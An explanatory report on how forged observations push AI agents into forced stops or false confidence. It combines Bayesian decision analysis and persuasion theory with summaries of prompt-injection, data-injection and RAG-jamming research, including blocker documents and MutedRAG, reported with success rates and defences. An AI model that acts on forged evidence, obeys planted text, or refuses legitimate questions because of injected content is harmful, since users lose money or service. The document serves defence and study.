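# Adversarial observations that stop or falsely reassure an autonomous agent

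## How an agent turns observations into decisions

An AI agent is a system that works towards a goal by repeatedly observing, deciding and acting, often through software tools. Most current agents run on a large language model, a program that reads and generates text. People use them to answer email, browse the web, write and run code, and settle customer disputes. For these tasks the agent has to read material from outside, such as web pages, invoices, comments and the output of other programs. An observation is anything the agent reads from outside, even a single log line or sensor value.

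A forged observation is one whose content an attacker chose or altered. It can cause a forced stop, which is a halt, refusal or endless detour on a task that was safe and feasible. It can also cause false reassurance, which is unjustified confidence that a claim is true or an action is safe. Both failures arise when the agent uses what it reads to decide what to do.

### The loop and where outside content enters it

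An agent keeps its working record in its context, a single long text. The context begins with the system prompt, where the developer describes the available tools and sets the agent's rules, followed by the user's request. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes what follows as a cycle. The agent sends the whole context to the model, which returns either a final answer or a tool call. If the model returns a tool call, the agent runs the tool, adds the result to the context and sends the longer text back to the model.

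*Breaking Agent Backbones* (Bazinska, Mathys et al., 2025) treats each call to the model as stateless, meaning that the model carries nothing over from the previous call except what the context contains. The agent has to work out what it "believes" at step twelve from that text alone. A forged line that entered at step two is still part of the input unless the software has trimmed it. In the paper's formal description, the loop ends when the model's output signals a stop or when the number of steps reaches a limit. An attacker can try to force a stop by giving the model grounds to stop or by keeping it busy until the steps run out.

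One of several ways outside content enters the context is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software fetches documents relevant to a question and gives them to the model to answer from. RAG supplies facts that the model's training did not and reduces the number of facts the model makes up. *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?* (Zhan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a "grounding paradox", in which an agent that defers to outside sources invents less but, because it defers to them, is more exposed to whatever they contain.

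Observations also arrive in tool replies, and a single reply can mix parts that deserve different levels of trust. When an agent fetches an email, the mail service fills in the sender's address, but the sender can write anything in the body. Many agents also keep a memory, made up of notes from earlier sessions that the software loads into later ones, so a forged observation can return weeks later looking like the agent's own record. Agents that run machinery also read sensors. A Google DeepMind paper on "AI agent traps", summarised by The Decoder, sorts attacks by what they target: perception, reasoning, memory, action, interactions between agents, or the human supervisor.

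### A rule for moving from belief to action

Suppose an agent has to decide whether to install a software update. Before it reads anything, it assigns a probability of 0.8 that the update is safe, which is its prior. It installs the update if the probability is 0.9 or above, stops if it is 0.5 or below, and checks further in between, where another check is worth the time and effort. The threshold for installing is high because a malicious update usually does more damage than a delay. In the 1940s, Abraham Wald developed a similar statistical test for quality control in factories, in which sampling continues until the evidence crosses one of two thresholds.

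Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a report should move the belief. It is simplest in odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A prior of 0.8 means odds of 0.8/0.2, or 4. Then

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{report} \mid \text{safe})}{P(\text{report} \mid \text{unsafe})}$$

The fraction is the likelihood ratio: how much more probable the report is if the update is safe than if it is unsafe.

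Suppose the agent consults a scanning service that returns "safe" for 80% of safe updates and 10% of unsafe ones. A "safe" report has a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.1 = 8. It raises the odds that the update is safe from 4 to 32, a probability of 32/33, or about 0.97, and the agent installs the update. The service returns "unsafe" for 20% of safe updates and 90% of unsafe ones, so an "unsafe" report has a likelihood ratio of 0.2/0.9, or about 0.22. It lowers the odds from 4 to about 0.89, a probability of about 0.47, and the agent stops.

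The probability thresholds of 0.9 and 0.5 correspond to odds of 9 and 1. From starting odds of 4, a report triggers installation if its likelihood ratio is at least 2.25, and a stop if it is at most 0.25. This scanner's reports are strong enough to trigger either outcome, so a single report, real or forged, decides whether the agent installs or stops.

If 80 of 100 updates are safe, an agent with an honest scanner installs 66 (64 safe, 2 unsafe) and stops on 34 (16 safe, 18 unsafe). An attacker who writes the scanner's reports can get all 20 unsafe updates installed instead of 2, or block all 80 safe ones instead of 16. The agent's arithmetic is correct in every case, but it assumes an honest scanner, which passes 80% of safe updates and 10% of unsafe ones. To allow for forgery, the agent has to use different percentages in the formula.

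If the agent reads several reports before it acts, it multiplies their likelihood ratios. One "safe" and one "unsafe" report from two such scanners give odds of about 7.1, a probability of 0.88, so the agent keeps checking. Multiplying is valid only if the reports are independent given whether the update is safe. If the second scanner copies the first, the agent counts the same evidence twice.

### How far language models follow the rule

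A language model that reads a scanner's report generates text without explicitly computing any of this, and the agent's software may contain no probability or threshold. The two-threshold rule gives the response that the evidence warrants, which serves as a standard for measuring what an agent does.

Recent models can do the arithmetic of Bayesian updating almost correctly. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that larger and more capable models adjust their probabilities more consistently with the theorem. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) tested models on invented protein classes, with the prior and all the measurement probabilities written into the prompt. Five open models that had to answer immediately drifted from the correct probabilities within a few experiments. They ended with at least 30 percentage points less probability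 on the right answer than a Bayesian agent that chose its own experiments. The three that have a reasoning mode were nearly exact with it switched on. On a harder version with no closed-form solution, models reported results from simulations they had never run. Gemini 2.5 Pro matched the Bayesian agent on this version once it could execute code.

However, these models were given the likelihoods. An agent reading a web page has to estimate how often such pages turn up when the claim is false. Making that estimate is the harder part of the job, and a forger interferes with it. A model also doesn't always have one stable belief. When Filbry and colleagues put related forecasting questions to a model in separate conversations, its probabilities contradicted one another in more than half of the scenarios for almost every combination of model and test. Within a single conversation, the stronger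 models were mostly consistent.

The second half of the rule, from belief to action, looks even weaker. In *Beyond Belief*, Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026) had five models rate the credibility of 196 false notices on a seven-point scale, then gave them a user's request and the tools to carry it out. Under a threshold rule, a low rating should block the action. Yet when models had rated a notice 3 or lower, they still made the harmful tool call in 27% (Gemini 3.6 Flash) to 99% (Qwen3-14B) of cases. This was partly because the user's message asked for the action directly. Without that direct request, the models made fewer harmful calls, but also fewer legitimate ones. Four of the five are fairly small open models, and the fifth, Gemini 3.6 Flash, did best by a wide margin. Even so, an agent's stated doubts don't reliably predict what it will do. Asking for the rating did offer mild protection,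 since harmful calls rose by 15 points on average when the researchers left that step out.

### Injected instructions and injected evidence

A forged scanner report is evidence offered for a factual claim, whereas security researchers have mostly studied content that contains instructions for the agent. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in content the model reads, and the model may obey them as if they came from its user. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* describes the attacker as a third party, neither the user nor the AI. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining prompt injection*, traces the name "prompt injection" to the programmer Simon Willison in September 2022, and the indirect form to a paper by Kai Greshake and five co-authors in February 2023.

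The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) explains in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* that current agents are vulnerable because they generally have to combine trusted instructions and untrusted data in one input, with no clear separation between them. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark that ran 41,824 attacks on agents built from 19 models, a substantial fraction of the attacks succeeded, and greater capability did not by itself make a model robust.

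Instructions and evidence can look similar on a web page, as two examples in *Attacks by Content* (Schlichtkrull, 2025) show. One website offers airline tickets for £100 and tells the agent to ignore competitors, even cheaper ones. Another offers the same tickets and promises to refund 90% of the price after three days. The second site contains no command, only a statement that might be true. If the statement is false, an agent that buys there wastes its user's money just as one that obeys the first site does, but a filter that looks for commands won't detect it.

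*Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026) measures how often such attacks succeed. Each of its 90 cases keeps the harmful outcome fixed and varies which part of the decision the planted text targets. In one case, an agent settles a dispute over damaged goods. The platform's record authorises a refund of $899.99, but the buyer submits "evidence" meant to obtain $1,074.99. The buyer can demand the larger sum outright, misquote the refund policy, or claim that the displayed figure leaves out a repair allowance. The table restates the paper's six targets in terms of the software update and gives the success rates, averaged over five models.

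| What the planted text targets | Counterpart in the update example | Success, no defence | Success, detect-and-remove filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | What the agent should do | 15.0% | 2.4% |
| Decision rule | Where the thresholds lie | 21.2% | 5.4% |
| Consequences | What a bad install or a delay would cost | 13.7% | 2.7% |
| Available actions | Whether further checks are possible | 19.0% | 3.9% |
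| Reading of observations | What an "unsafe" report means | 12.4% | 9.5% |
| Current state | Whether the update is safe | 18.6% | 12.1% |

The filter works well against attacks on the goal but poorly against those in the last two rows, where the text reads like ordinary task data. In the two models that Zhang and colleagues examined closely, it completely removed 78–85% of the goal attacks but only 26–34% of those on observations and state. The gap remained when they reworded the attacks. None of the five models is among the newest, so the table's exact figures will become outdated sooner than the gap between its rows.

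Choi and colleagues found a wider gap with data forged to look like a trusted field, such as the name of a comment's author. Against the best agent defences they tried, injected instructions succeeded in 0–0.7% of attempts, while forged data succeeded in up to 50%.

Training a better detector may not be enough to stop prompt injections. In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) wrote pairs of business emails that differ in one clause, which in one version claims an authorisation that the user never gave. Two injection classifiers scored 0.43 and 0.59 at telling the versions apart, where 0.5 is chance. The test is slightly unfair because the classifiers are designed to detect wording typical of injections and were given only the email, but real filters often lack context beyond the message too. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection*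 (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, and that catching them with an input filter becomes as hard as detecting a lie.

Refusing all outside claims does not solve the problem either, because the agent will also disregard true ones. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian give the example of a refund request that says the department head has approved it, which may be true. CaMeL, the strictest defence in Zhang and colleagues' comparison, let through only 1.3% of attacks, but agents using it completed just 13.3% of their ordinary tasks. A defence that strict keeps the agent from doing most of its work, as a forced stop would.

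Zhang and colleagues suggest checking whether a source has the authority to settle the question at hand. This would catch a buyer who rewrites the refund policy, but not a forged scanner report, because the scanner is the source the agent is supposed to consult. They class such a false claim as misinformation and note that detecting it ordinarily takes independent evidence.

### What the attacker can and cannot do

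In this threat model, the attacker controls some of the agent's observations but has no access to the model, its instructions or its user. This excludes poisoned training data, stolen or altered model weights, and users who try to talk their own assistant out of its rules. The attacker aims to push the agent across one of the two thresholds when it would not have crossed without this interference.

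Within those limits, researchers make different assumptions about what the attacker can change. In Choi and colleagues' work, the attacker can write only where outsiders may write, such as in a comment or an email, and the tools are not compromised. Zhang and colleagues also assume that the attacker places the text before the agent starts and does not know the exact task. Zhan and colleagues assume a stronger attacker, who can change what a tool returns. In the software update example, the first two attackers could post a false review of the release, but only the third could change the scanner's output. Most of the mathematical defences depend on how many observations the attacker controls out of the total the agent reads.

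The attacker can also adapt and try again. In tests on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now long superseded, CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute raised the success rate of injected instructions from 11% with the strongest existing attack to 81% with one developed for that model. CAISI also raised the average success rate across five malicious tasks from 57% to 80% by attempting each task 25 times instead of once. A low success rate per attempt therefore protects an agent only if repeated attempts are limited or difficult, and an attacker can usually post more false reports about an update with little effort.

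## How far one forged observation can move a belief

An attacker who can show an agent one false report can often show it the same report three times. Suppose the agent starts with a 0.2 probability that an update is safe, or odds of 0.25, and installs at a probability of 0.9. The scanner from the earlier example returns "safe", a report with a likelihood ratio of 8. This raises the odds to 2 and the probability to 0.67, which is too low to install. Now suppose the scanner's verdict also appears on a download page and in a forum post, and the agent mistakes the three reports for separate scans. It multiplies the original odds by 8 three times, which gives odds of 128, or a probability of 0.99. The agent then installs the update, although the two extra reports added no information.

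### Copies counted as confirmations

Statisticians call this error double counting, and economists who study it in people call it correlation neglect. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes correlation neglect as mistaking agreement between sources for independent corroboration. Wittgenstein's example, retold in *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026), is a man who doubts a newspaper story and buys a second copy of the paper to check it.

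Copied reports are common even without an attacker. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) searched 200,000 English news articles and found that 18.9% had a near-copy at another outlet. Most of these were wire stories, syndicated pieces or articles shared between papers with the same owner. The true share is probably higher, because the sample left out most of the collection it came from. Some language models treat such copies as confirmation. Llama 3.2, a small model, accepted 6% of false claims about invented people after one report and 71% after three identical reprints.

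Reports can be partly independent. Two newspapers that each rewrite the same wire story give slightly more evidence than two copies of one paper, since each might catch an error that the other missed. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, calculated how much more. In their model, each report is right 65% of the time, and reports from one source share some of their errors. The table shows how many independent reports three agreeing reports from one source are worth.

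| Correlation between the reports' errors | Second report adds | Third report adds | Total value of the three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 0.3 | 0.53 | 0.18 | 1.70 |
| 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.03 | 1.27 |
| 1 (copies) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

Even a modest correlation removes most of the third report's value. But the popular remedy of counting each source once is exact only in the bottom row, and it discards two thirds of the evidence in the top row. When the prompt disclosed the correlation, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave the reports almost exactly the right weight, while the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 overcounted them.

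Nobody tells an agent reading the web how correlated the reports it finds are, and the agent generally cannot work this out from the reports themselves. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (Bara, 2026) proves this by showing that the same set of reports can come from one piece of evidence retold several times or from several separate pieces, and that the two cases call for different beliefs. In the paper's experiment, a language-model agent produced up to 32 reports from one synthetic document, and a simple rule combined them as if they were independent. The rule's 95% intervals contained the true value 94% of the time with one report, but only 26% of the time with 32.

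Grouping reports by similar wording doesn't reliably show how many sources they came from. Bara tested a filter that estimates the number of sources this way. Changing the wording moved its estimate by about 1.4 sources on average, while quadrupling the real number of sources moved it by 0.04. An attacker posing as many independent sources (a Sybil attack) can exploit this, because rewording a report takes almost no effort.

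### Allowing for forgery

An agent that counts a report only once still trusts the scanner's published error rates, so the next step is to include the possibility of forgery in the likelihood ratio.

Let *e* be the probability that an attacker controls the source, and assume that a source under the attacker's control always says "safe". A "safe" report on a safe update can then arise in two ways. The source is honest, with probability 1 − *e*, and passes the update, with probability 0.8. Or the attacker controls the source, with probability *e*, and the report is certain. The same reasoning applies to an unsafe update, with 0.1 in place of 0.8. So

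$$\frac{P(\text{"safe"} \mid \text{safe})}{P(\text{"safe"} \mid \text{unsafe})} = \frac{(1-e)\times 0.8 + e}{(1-e)\times 0.1 + e} \le \frac{1}{e}$$

The limit on the right holds because the numerator is a probability, so it is at most 1, and the denominator is at least *e*. The limit applies however accurate the scanner is. An agent that thinks an attacker controls one source in a hundred should never let a single report multiply its odds by more than 100.

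The French mathematician Poisson long ago derived a closely related result for human witnesses, as a 2019 *English Translation of Poisson's "Recherches sur la probabilité des jugements"* shows. If a witness is right with probability *p* and reports an event with a far smaller prior probability *q*, the event's probability after the testimony is only about *q*/(1 − *p*). The witness's error rate, 1 − *p*, corresponds to *e*. Poisson concluded that we may reasonably disbelieve our own senses when they show us something contrary to the laws of nature.

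The next table returns to the original update, with a prior of 0.8 and odds of 4.

| Probability of forgery, *e* | Limit 1/*e* | Likelihood ratio of "safe" | Belief after one "safe" report | Agent's action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 8.0 | 0.97 | installs |
| 0.01 | 100 | 7.4 | 0.97 | installs |
| 0.1 | 10 | 4.3 | 0.95 | installs |
| 0.2 | 5 | 3.0 | 0.92 | installs |
| 0.4 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 0.88 | keeps checking |

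The agent installs the update only if the ratio is at least 2.25, and the scanner's reports fall below that once *e* passes about 0.32. A perfect scanner's reports would meet the threshold until *e* passes 4/9, or about 0.44. Beyond that, no single "safe" report from any scanner is enough for the agent to install the update.

A forged "safe" report and an honest one look the same to the agent, so any discount applies to both. At *e* = 0.2 the agent is less confident than before, but a forged report still gets a malicious update installed. At *e* = 0.4 neither forged nor honest reports persuade the agent to install an update. If it has no other check, safe updates then wait indefinitely, which is what an attacker trying to force a stop wants. Such an attacker may not have to forge a report, since a credible rumour that the scanner has been compromised would have the same effect.

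If forgers always say "safe", an "unsafe" report must be genuine and keeps its full ratio of 0.22. A forger with the opposite aim can exploit this by sending "unsafe". If the agent allows for forged sources that always say "unsafe", the ratio of such a report cannot fall below *e*, and the margin is much thinner than for "safe" reports. Once the agent suspects forgery in more than about 3% of cases, one "unsafe" report no longer lowers its belief to the stopping threshold of 0.5, so it keeps checking.

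The formula also assumes that the attacker is equally likely to control the source whether or not the update is safe. Someone who ships malware has little reason to forge reports about other people's harmless updates. Suppose the attacker forges a "safe" report for every unsafe update and none for safe ones. A "safe" report then appears for 80% of safe updates and 100% of unsafe ones. Its likelihood ratio is 0.8, so it lowers the probability that the update is safe from 0.80 to 0.76.

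### When too much agreement is a bad sign

Repeating a scan after a weak report adds evidence if the scanner's errors vary from run to run. But an attacker who controls the scanner controls every run, so more scans do not make forgery less likely.

With *e* = 0.2, one "safe" report has a likelihood ratio of 3.0. Two in a row have a combined ratio of 3.4, which raises the belief from 0.80 to 0.93. The combined ratio then falls to 3.0 for three reports, 2.3 for five and 2.05 for six. The sixth "safe" report brings the belief back below the agent's threshold of 0.9, so the agent would no longer install the update. The ratio falls because an honest scanner passes a safe update only 80% of the time, so six passes in a row are unusual for an honest scanner but are what a forged one produces.

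*Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) works through this effect for police line-ups. It uses error rates from experiments, in which a witness picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one an estimated 13% of the time. It then adds a small chance that the line-up is biased, in which case 90% of witnesses pick the suspect regardless of guilt. If 1% of line-ups are biased and the prior probability of guilt is one half, no number of unanimous witnesses can raise the probability of guilt to 95%. If only one line-up in ten thousand is biased, that probability peaks at five unanimous witnesses, and ten are weaker evidence than three. The paper connects this to a rule in ancient Jewish law that a defendant went free if all the judges voted to condemn him.

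The effect depends on the honest source making mistakes fairly often. A scanner that passes 99.9% of safe updates would normally report "safe" six times in a row, so that agreement would not be suspicious. The 1/*e* limit is more general and applies to the whole run of reports whenever one attacker would control all of them.

The benefit of independent control can be calculated by returning to the doubtful update, with its prior of 0.2, and supposing that three separately run scanners all report "safe". If each scanner independently has a 0.2 chance of being controlled by an attacker, their ratios multiply to 27 and the belief rises to 0.87. If a single attacker controls either all three or none, the combined ratio is 3.04 and the belief rises only to 0.43. The agent that ignored both forgery and copying reached 0.99.

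### Persuading an agent that knows the rules

The forger considered so far follows a fixed rule. Economists have studied a more capable opponent, who designs reports to gain as much as possible from a reader who knows exactly what the sender is doing.

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) uses the example of a prosecutor and a judge. The judge starts with a probability of 0.3 that the defendant is guilty and convicts if it reaches 0.5. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. He chooses how to investigate, including which tests to run and which witnesses to question, but must by law report the result truthfully. The judge knows which investigation he chose.

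Suppose 30 of 100 defendants are guilty. If the investigation always found the truth, the judge would convict 30 people. The prosecutor can get more convictions by choosing an investigation that returns "guilty" for every guilty defendant and for three in seven innocent ones, which is 30 of each. A "guilty" result then means an even chance of guilt, which is just enough for the judge to convict. The judge therefore convicts 60 people, while knowing that only 30 of the 100 are guilty.

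Bayes' rule does impose one constraint on the prosecutor. Averaged over all the results that might come back, the judge's later belief must equal the prior. Here the belief is 0.5 in 60% of cases and 0 in the other 40%, an average of 0.3. A report that raises the belief in some cases has to lower it in others. This gives a ceiling on how often any sender can trigger an action. If the reader acts only when the belief is at least *t*, and acts with probability *A*, the average belief is at least *A* × *t*. Since the average equals the prior,

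$$A \le \frac{\text{prior}}{t}$$

For the judge this is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6, which the prosecutor's scheme attains.

In the software update example, the prior probability that an update is safe is 0.8, and the agent installs it if that probability reaches 0.9. A sender whose rule the agent knows can therefore get at most about 89 of 100 updates installed, all 80 safe ones and about 9 of the 20 unsafe ones. The unsuspecting agent described earlier installed all 20 unsafe ones. Forced stops are limited in the same way. The agent stops when the probability that an update is unsafe reaches 0.5, and that probability starts at 0.2, so the sender can stop at most 40 updates in 100, the 20 unsafe ones and 20 safe ones. The unsuspecting agent let an attacker block all 80 safe ones.

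The prosecutor's scheme follows the same forgery formula. If someone overrides a perfect investigation with "guilty" in three cases out of seven, then *e* = 3/7 and a "guilty" report has a likelihood ratio of 1/*e* = 7/3, which raises the judge's odds of guilt from 3/7 to exactly 1. For the update, 4/9 is the forgery rate at which even a perfect scanner's report would stop affecting the decision. The sender does best by forging as often as possible while the reader still acts on the report.

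Kamenica and Gentzkow also show that a sender benefits from persuasion if the reader would not take the desired action anyway, there is some information the sender would want to share, and a slight change in belief would not change the reader's default action. An agent whose belief is between its two thresholds, and which is waiting for more evidence, meets these conditions for an attacker who wants it to install.

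### When messages carry no information

The prosecutor's results persuade because he has to report them truthfully, whereas the writer of an anonymous web page does not have to be truthful. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) studies this second situation, called cheap talk, in which an informed sender can send any message without penalty and the reader knows it.

Messages carry no information if the sender wants the same action whatever the truth is and the reader has only two actions to choose from. Wolitzky (2024) gives this as a standard case in *Lecture 4*, from his MIT course notes. If "safe" made the agent more likely to install, an attacker who always wants installation would say "safe" about every update. The agent, knowing this, would have no reason to react to the word, so the message's likelihood ratio is 1 and the agent's belief stays at the prior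 of 0.8.

An agent can learn something from a sender whose interests partly match its own. Suppose a vendor rates the urgency of updates from 0 to 1, with all levels equally likely, and would like the agent to treat each update as 0.1 more urgent than it really is. The agent cannot trust an exact rating, because the vendor would inflate it. But the vendor can credibly report whether the urgency is above or below 0.3, and the agent then acts on the midpoint of that range, either 0.15 or 0.65. At an urgency of exactly 0.3, the vendor would like the agent to act on 0.4, which is equally far from both midpoints, so it gains nothing by misreporting. As the vendor's bias grows, the lower range shrinks, and at a bias of 0.25 it disappears. Crawford and Sobel found that this kind of reporting in ranges occurs in general, and that under further assumptions the reader of the report does better as the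 two sides' preferences move closer together.

A reader may ignore even a trustworthy vendor. Wolitzky notes that every cheap-talk game has a "babbling" equilibrium, in which the reader ignores all messages and the sender therefore has no reason to make them informative.

Most real sources fall between the prosecutor and the anonymous web page. In *Persuasion via Weak Institutions*, Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin (2022) model a report that follows its announced procedure with some probability and otherwise contains whatever the sender wants. This is the *e* of the forgery formula, except that the sender now plans around it. In their example, a government wants a firm to invest and has the central bank report on the economy. At first, the firm thinks a good economy is as likely as a bad one. It makes a large investment, worth 2, if the probability of a good economy is at least 3/4, a small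 one, worth 1, if the probability is between 1/4 and 3/4, and none if it is at most 1/4.

If the government can't override the bank, it can design a report that raises the average investment to 1.5. If it can override the bank a third of the time, the average is still 1.33. With any more interference, the average drops to 1, which is what the firm would invest with no report. The drop comes there because of the 1/*e* limit. The firm starts at odds of 1 and needs odds of 3 to make a large investment, so the report can't lead to one once 1/*e* falls below 3.

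The firm earns more when the bank is somewhat corruptible, because a government that the firm partly distrusts has to commission a more revealing report to be believed. The firm's expected profit is 0.25 with the incorruptible bank and 0.33 with one that the government overrides a third of the time. This is somewhat reassuring for an agent whose vendors need its trust, but not for one facing an attacker who has taken over someone else's scanner.

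### Which assumptions fail for a deployed agent

The persuasion ceiling depends on the reader knowing the sender's rule, and a deployed agent rarely does. It sees a report, but not how often attackers forge such reports or what they write when they do. If an agent relies on the published error rates while an attacker writes every report, its belief will be 0.97 each time, so its average belief will also be 0.97 instead of the prior of 0.8. Bayes' rule keeps the average at the prior, and the 89% ceiling applies, only if the error rates in the formula describe the agent's actual source.

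The assumption of commitment also fails, because an attacker can change what a forged source reports from one day to the next. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that a sender who cannot commit never gains more than one who can, but their result again assumes a reader who understands the situation. In practice, an attacker exploits the reputation of a source that did commit, such as a scanner with years of accurate results.

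An agent could watch for changes in how often a source reports "safe". *Credible Persuasion* (Lin and Liu, 2024) shows that a sender who wants the same action regardless of the truth gains nothing by tampering if the overall frequency of each message has to stay the same. For example, an attacker who wants as many installations as possible gains nothing by moving a "safe" report from one update to another, because the total number of installations doesn't change. But an attacker who wants one particular malicious update installed gains a great deal from the swap, and a frequency check would probably miss it.

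The assumption that the prior is correct may be the easiest to overlook. The prior of 0.8 describes updates in general, but an attacker can influence which ones reach the agent. If only half of those that arrive are safe, then with *e* = 0.2 a "safe" report justifies a belief of 0.75 that the update is safe. The agent, still starting from 0.8, reaches 0.92 and installs it. Attackers can also choose falsehoods that fit what the agent already expects. According to *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026), models more readily adopt a source's error when it matches an answer they already find plausible.

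All of these models assume a reader who updates correctly. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) lists several kinds of reader who don't, including those who give evidence too much or too little weight. A common way to model overreaction is to raise the likelihood ratio to a power greater than 1. At *e* = 0.4, a "safe" report has a ratio of 1.9, and a careful agent keeps checking. With a power of 1.5, the ratio becomes 2.6 and the belief reaches 0.91, so the agent installs instead of checking further.

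A defence can relax some of these requirements. For example, Peter Huber's robust version of the likelihood-ratio test works without the forger's exact rule, but someone still has to supply an upper limit on the share of forged observations.

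## Documents and tool outputs that stop an agent

In the software update example, an attacker forges an "unsafe" report to stop the agent. But an agent that runs on a language model also stops for reasons unrelated to the update. It may find too little information, judge a request harmful, or conclude that its tools have broken. Attackers can forge evidence for each of these conclusions. They can also make the software around the model end the session, regardless of what the model concludes.

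A forced stop is hard to tell from an ordinary one. Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov (2024) point out in *Machine Against the RAG* that a refusal, unlike a wrong answer, contains no claim that a user can check against the facts. Language models also refuse often enough for one more refusal to pass unnoticed. One of the paper's examples is a business owner who can't delete bad reviews but can post a new one to keep them out of AI-written summaries.

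### Answers that seem to be missing

Shafran and colleagues tested blocker documents, which are planted to make a system that retrieves them decline to answer. They added one to a collection of millions of documents used by RAG systems that fetch the five documents closest to a question. The attacker could edit this document, query the system and read its replies, but did not know which model the system used and could not change the other documents.

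Each blocker was designed to make the system give one of three reasons for refusing: the documents contain too little information, an answer might be harmful, or an answer would be false or misleading. A question counted as jammed only if the system answered it without the blocker and refused to answer with it. The system retrieved the blocker for its intended question more than 97% of the time and never for any other question. The table averages the results over two document collections, two retrieval methods and the three reasons for refusing.

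| Model | Average share of questions jammed | Range across the 12 settings |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 65% | 58–72% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 58% | 44–73% |
| Llama-2-13B | 55% | 51–60% |
| Vicuna-7B | 46% | 41–54% |
| Vicuna-13B | 40% | 31–50% |
| Mistral-7B | 36% | 28–45% |

These models are all small, open and now old. Blockers made for them stopped larger models of the time, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on only 0–13% of questions. Blockers made directly against larger models stopped GPT-4o on one question in ten, and GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash on three in ten each. With only ten questions per model, these rates are very rough.

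The blocker takes one of the five places, so it might work just by pushing out a useful document. To test this, the researchers gave three of the models four documents and no blocker. Llama-2-7B lost 10% of the answers it had given before, Mistral-7B lost 5% and Vicuna-7B lost none. Most of the effect therefore comes from what the blocker contains.

A blocker document may give the model a false belief about its own evidence. When asked how many seasons a television series had, Llama-2-7B replied that the documents did not give the number, although it had answered the same question before the blocker was added. By Bayes' rule, the blocker should have had almost no effect, because a document that omits the number of seasons, or even calls it unknown, is very weak evidence against one that states it.

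The blockers in the table came from an automated search and read as gibberish, so they lacked even that weak evidence. GPT-4 was also used to write fluent blockers, one of which claimed that details of a film's shooting locations were hard to find. These are closer to forged evidence in the sense of the previous sections, and they did worse, jamming between 1% and 53% of questions depending on the setting. Plain instructions to refuse jammed up to 90%. These instructions worked best when they told the model to say it lacked information, and usually less well when they told it to call the question harmful or the answer misleading.

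Using two blockers instead of one weakened this attack, although extra copies made a false report more effective in the previous section. The share of jammed questions fell from 66% to 44% for Llama-2-7B and from 47% to 22% for Mistral-7B. The researchers had produced each blocker separately and suspect that the texts interfered with one another. An attacker might do better by designing the blockers to work together.

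### Safety scores and defences against jamming

Models with higher safety scores were easier to jam. Shafran and colleagues compared three 7-billion-parameter models on DecodingTrust, a trustworthiness benchmark. Llama-2-7B scored best both overall and on avoiding toxic text, and blockers stopped it most often. The proposed explanation is that reluctance to answer partly raises a model's score on such a benchmark, and blockers exploit that reluctance.

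This is plausible, but three models are too few to establish a correlation, and DecodingTrust had scored a modified version of one of them. Two other safety benchmarks also ranked Llama-2-7B safest, but their order for the other models did not match those models' resistance to jamming. On a fourth benchmark, some evaluations rated Llama-2-7B less safe than the others. The comparison better supports a more modest claim, that a good safety score does not indicate whether a model is hard to jam.

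Several defences worked against the gibberish blockers. The simplest is a filter based on perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model. Ordinary documents averaged about 16 and blockers about 291, so the filter can separate most of them. Fluent text, including plain instructions to refuse, has ordinary perplexity, so an attacker can use it to get round the filter.

Rewording the user's question before the search cut the jamming rate to between 2% and 16%. Depending on the model, it also left unanswered between 5% and 14% of the questions that the system had answered in their original wording, though a similar number gained an answer. In one case, the rewording translated a question about the Hindu festival of Holi into Hindi, and Llama-2-7B treated it as a question about Passover. Retrieving ten documents instead of five lowered the jamming rate only somewhat,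 from 66% to 51% for Llama-2-7B and from 39% to 26% for Vicuna-7B.

The team also tested StruQ and SecAlign, two ways of training a model to ignore instructions inside documents. StruQ cut the success rate of plain instructions from 40–70% to 10–25% on the two newer models in the test, but the gibberish blockers became more effective in eight of nine comparisons. The blockers get past StruQ because they contain no instruction for the model to ignore. Forged evidence gets past filters that look for commands for a similar reason. SecAlign kept the success rate of both kinds of attack at 20% or less, though its developers note that it may also make a model neglect legitimate instructions. The researchers used only 20 questions per setting in these tests, so small differences mean little.

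### Requests that a model has to refuse

A blocker can also exploit the rules that stop a model from helping with weapons or crime. *Hoist with His Own Petard* (Suo, Shang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack called MutedRAG, which plants text containing a request that any safety-trained model should refuse, worded to draw attention away from the user's question. The model mistakes the planted request for the user's and declines, though the text hasn't misled it about the world.

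The attack worked better than the earlier blockers on some models and collections. With one planted text per question, it stopped GPT-4 on 79% of questions from HotpotQA, a collection whose questions require facts from more than one document, and Llama-2-7B on 97%. It stopped GPT-4 on only about 25% of questions from two other collections. A planted text that supported a refusal but left out the forbidden request stopped GPT-4 on less than 4% of questions from any of the three collections.

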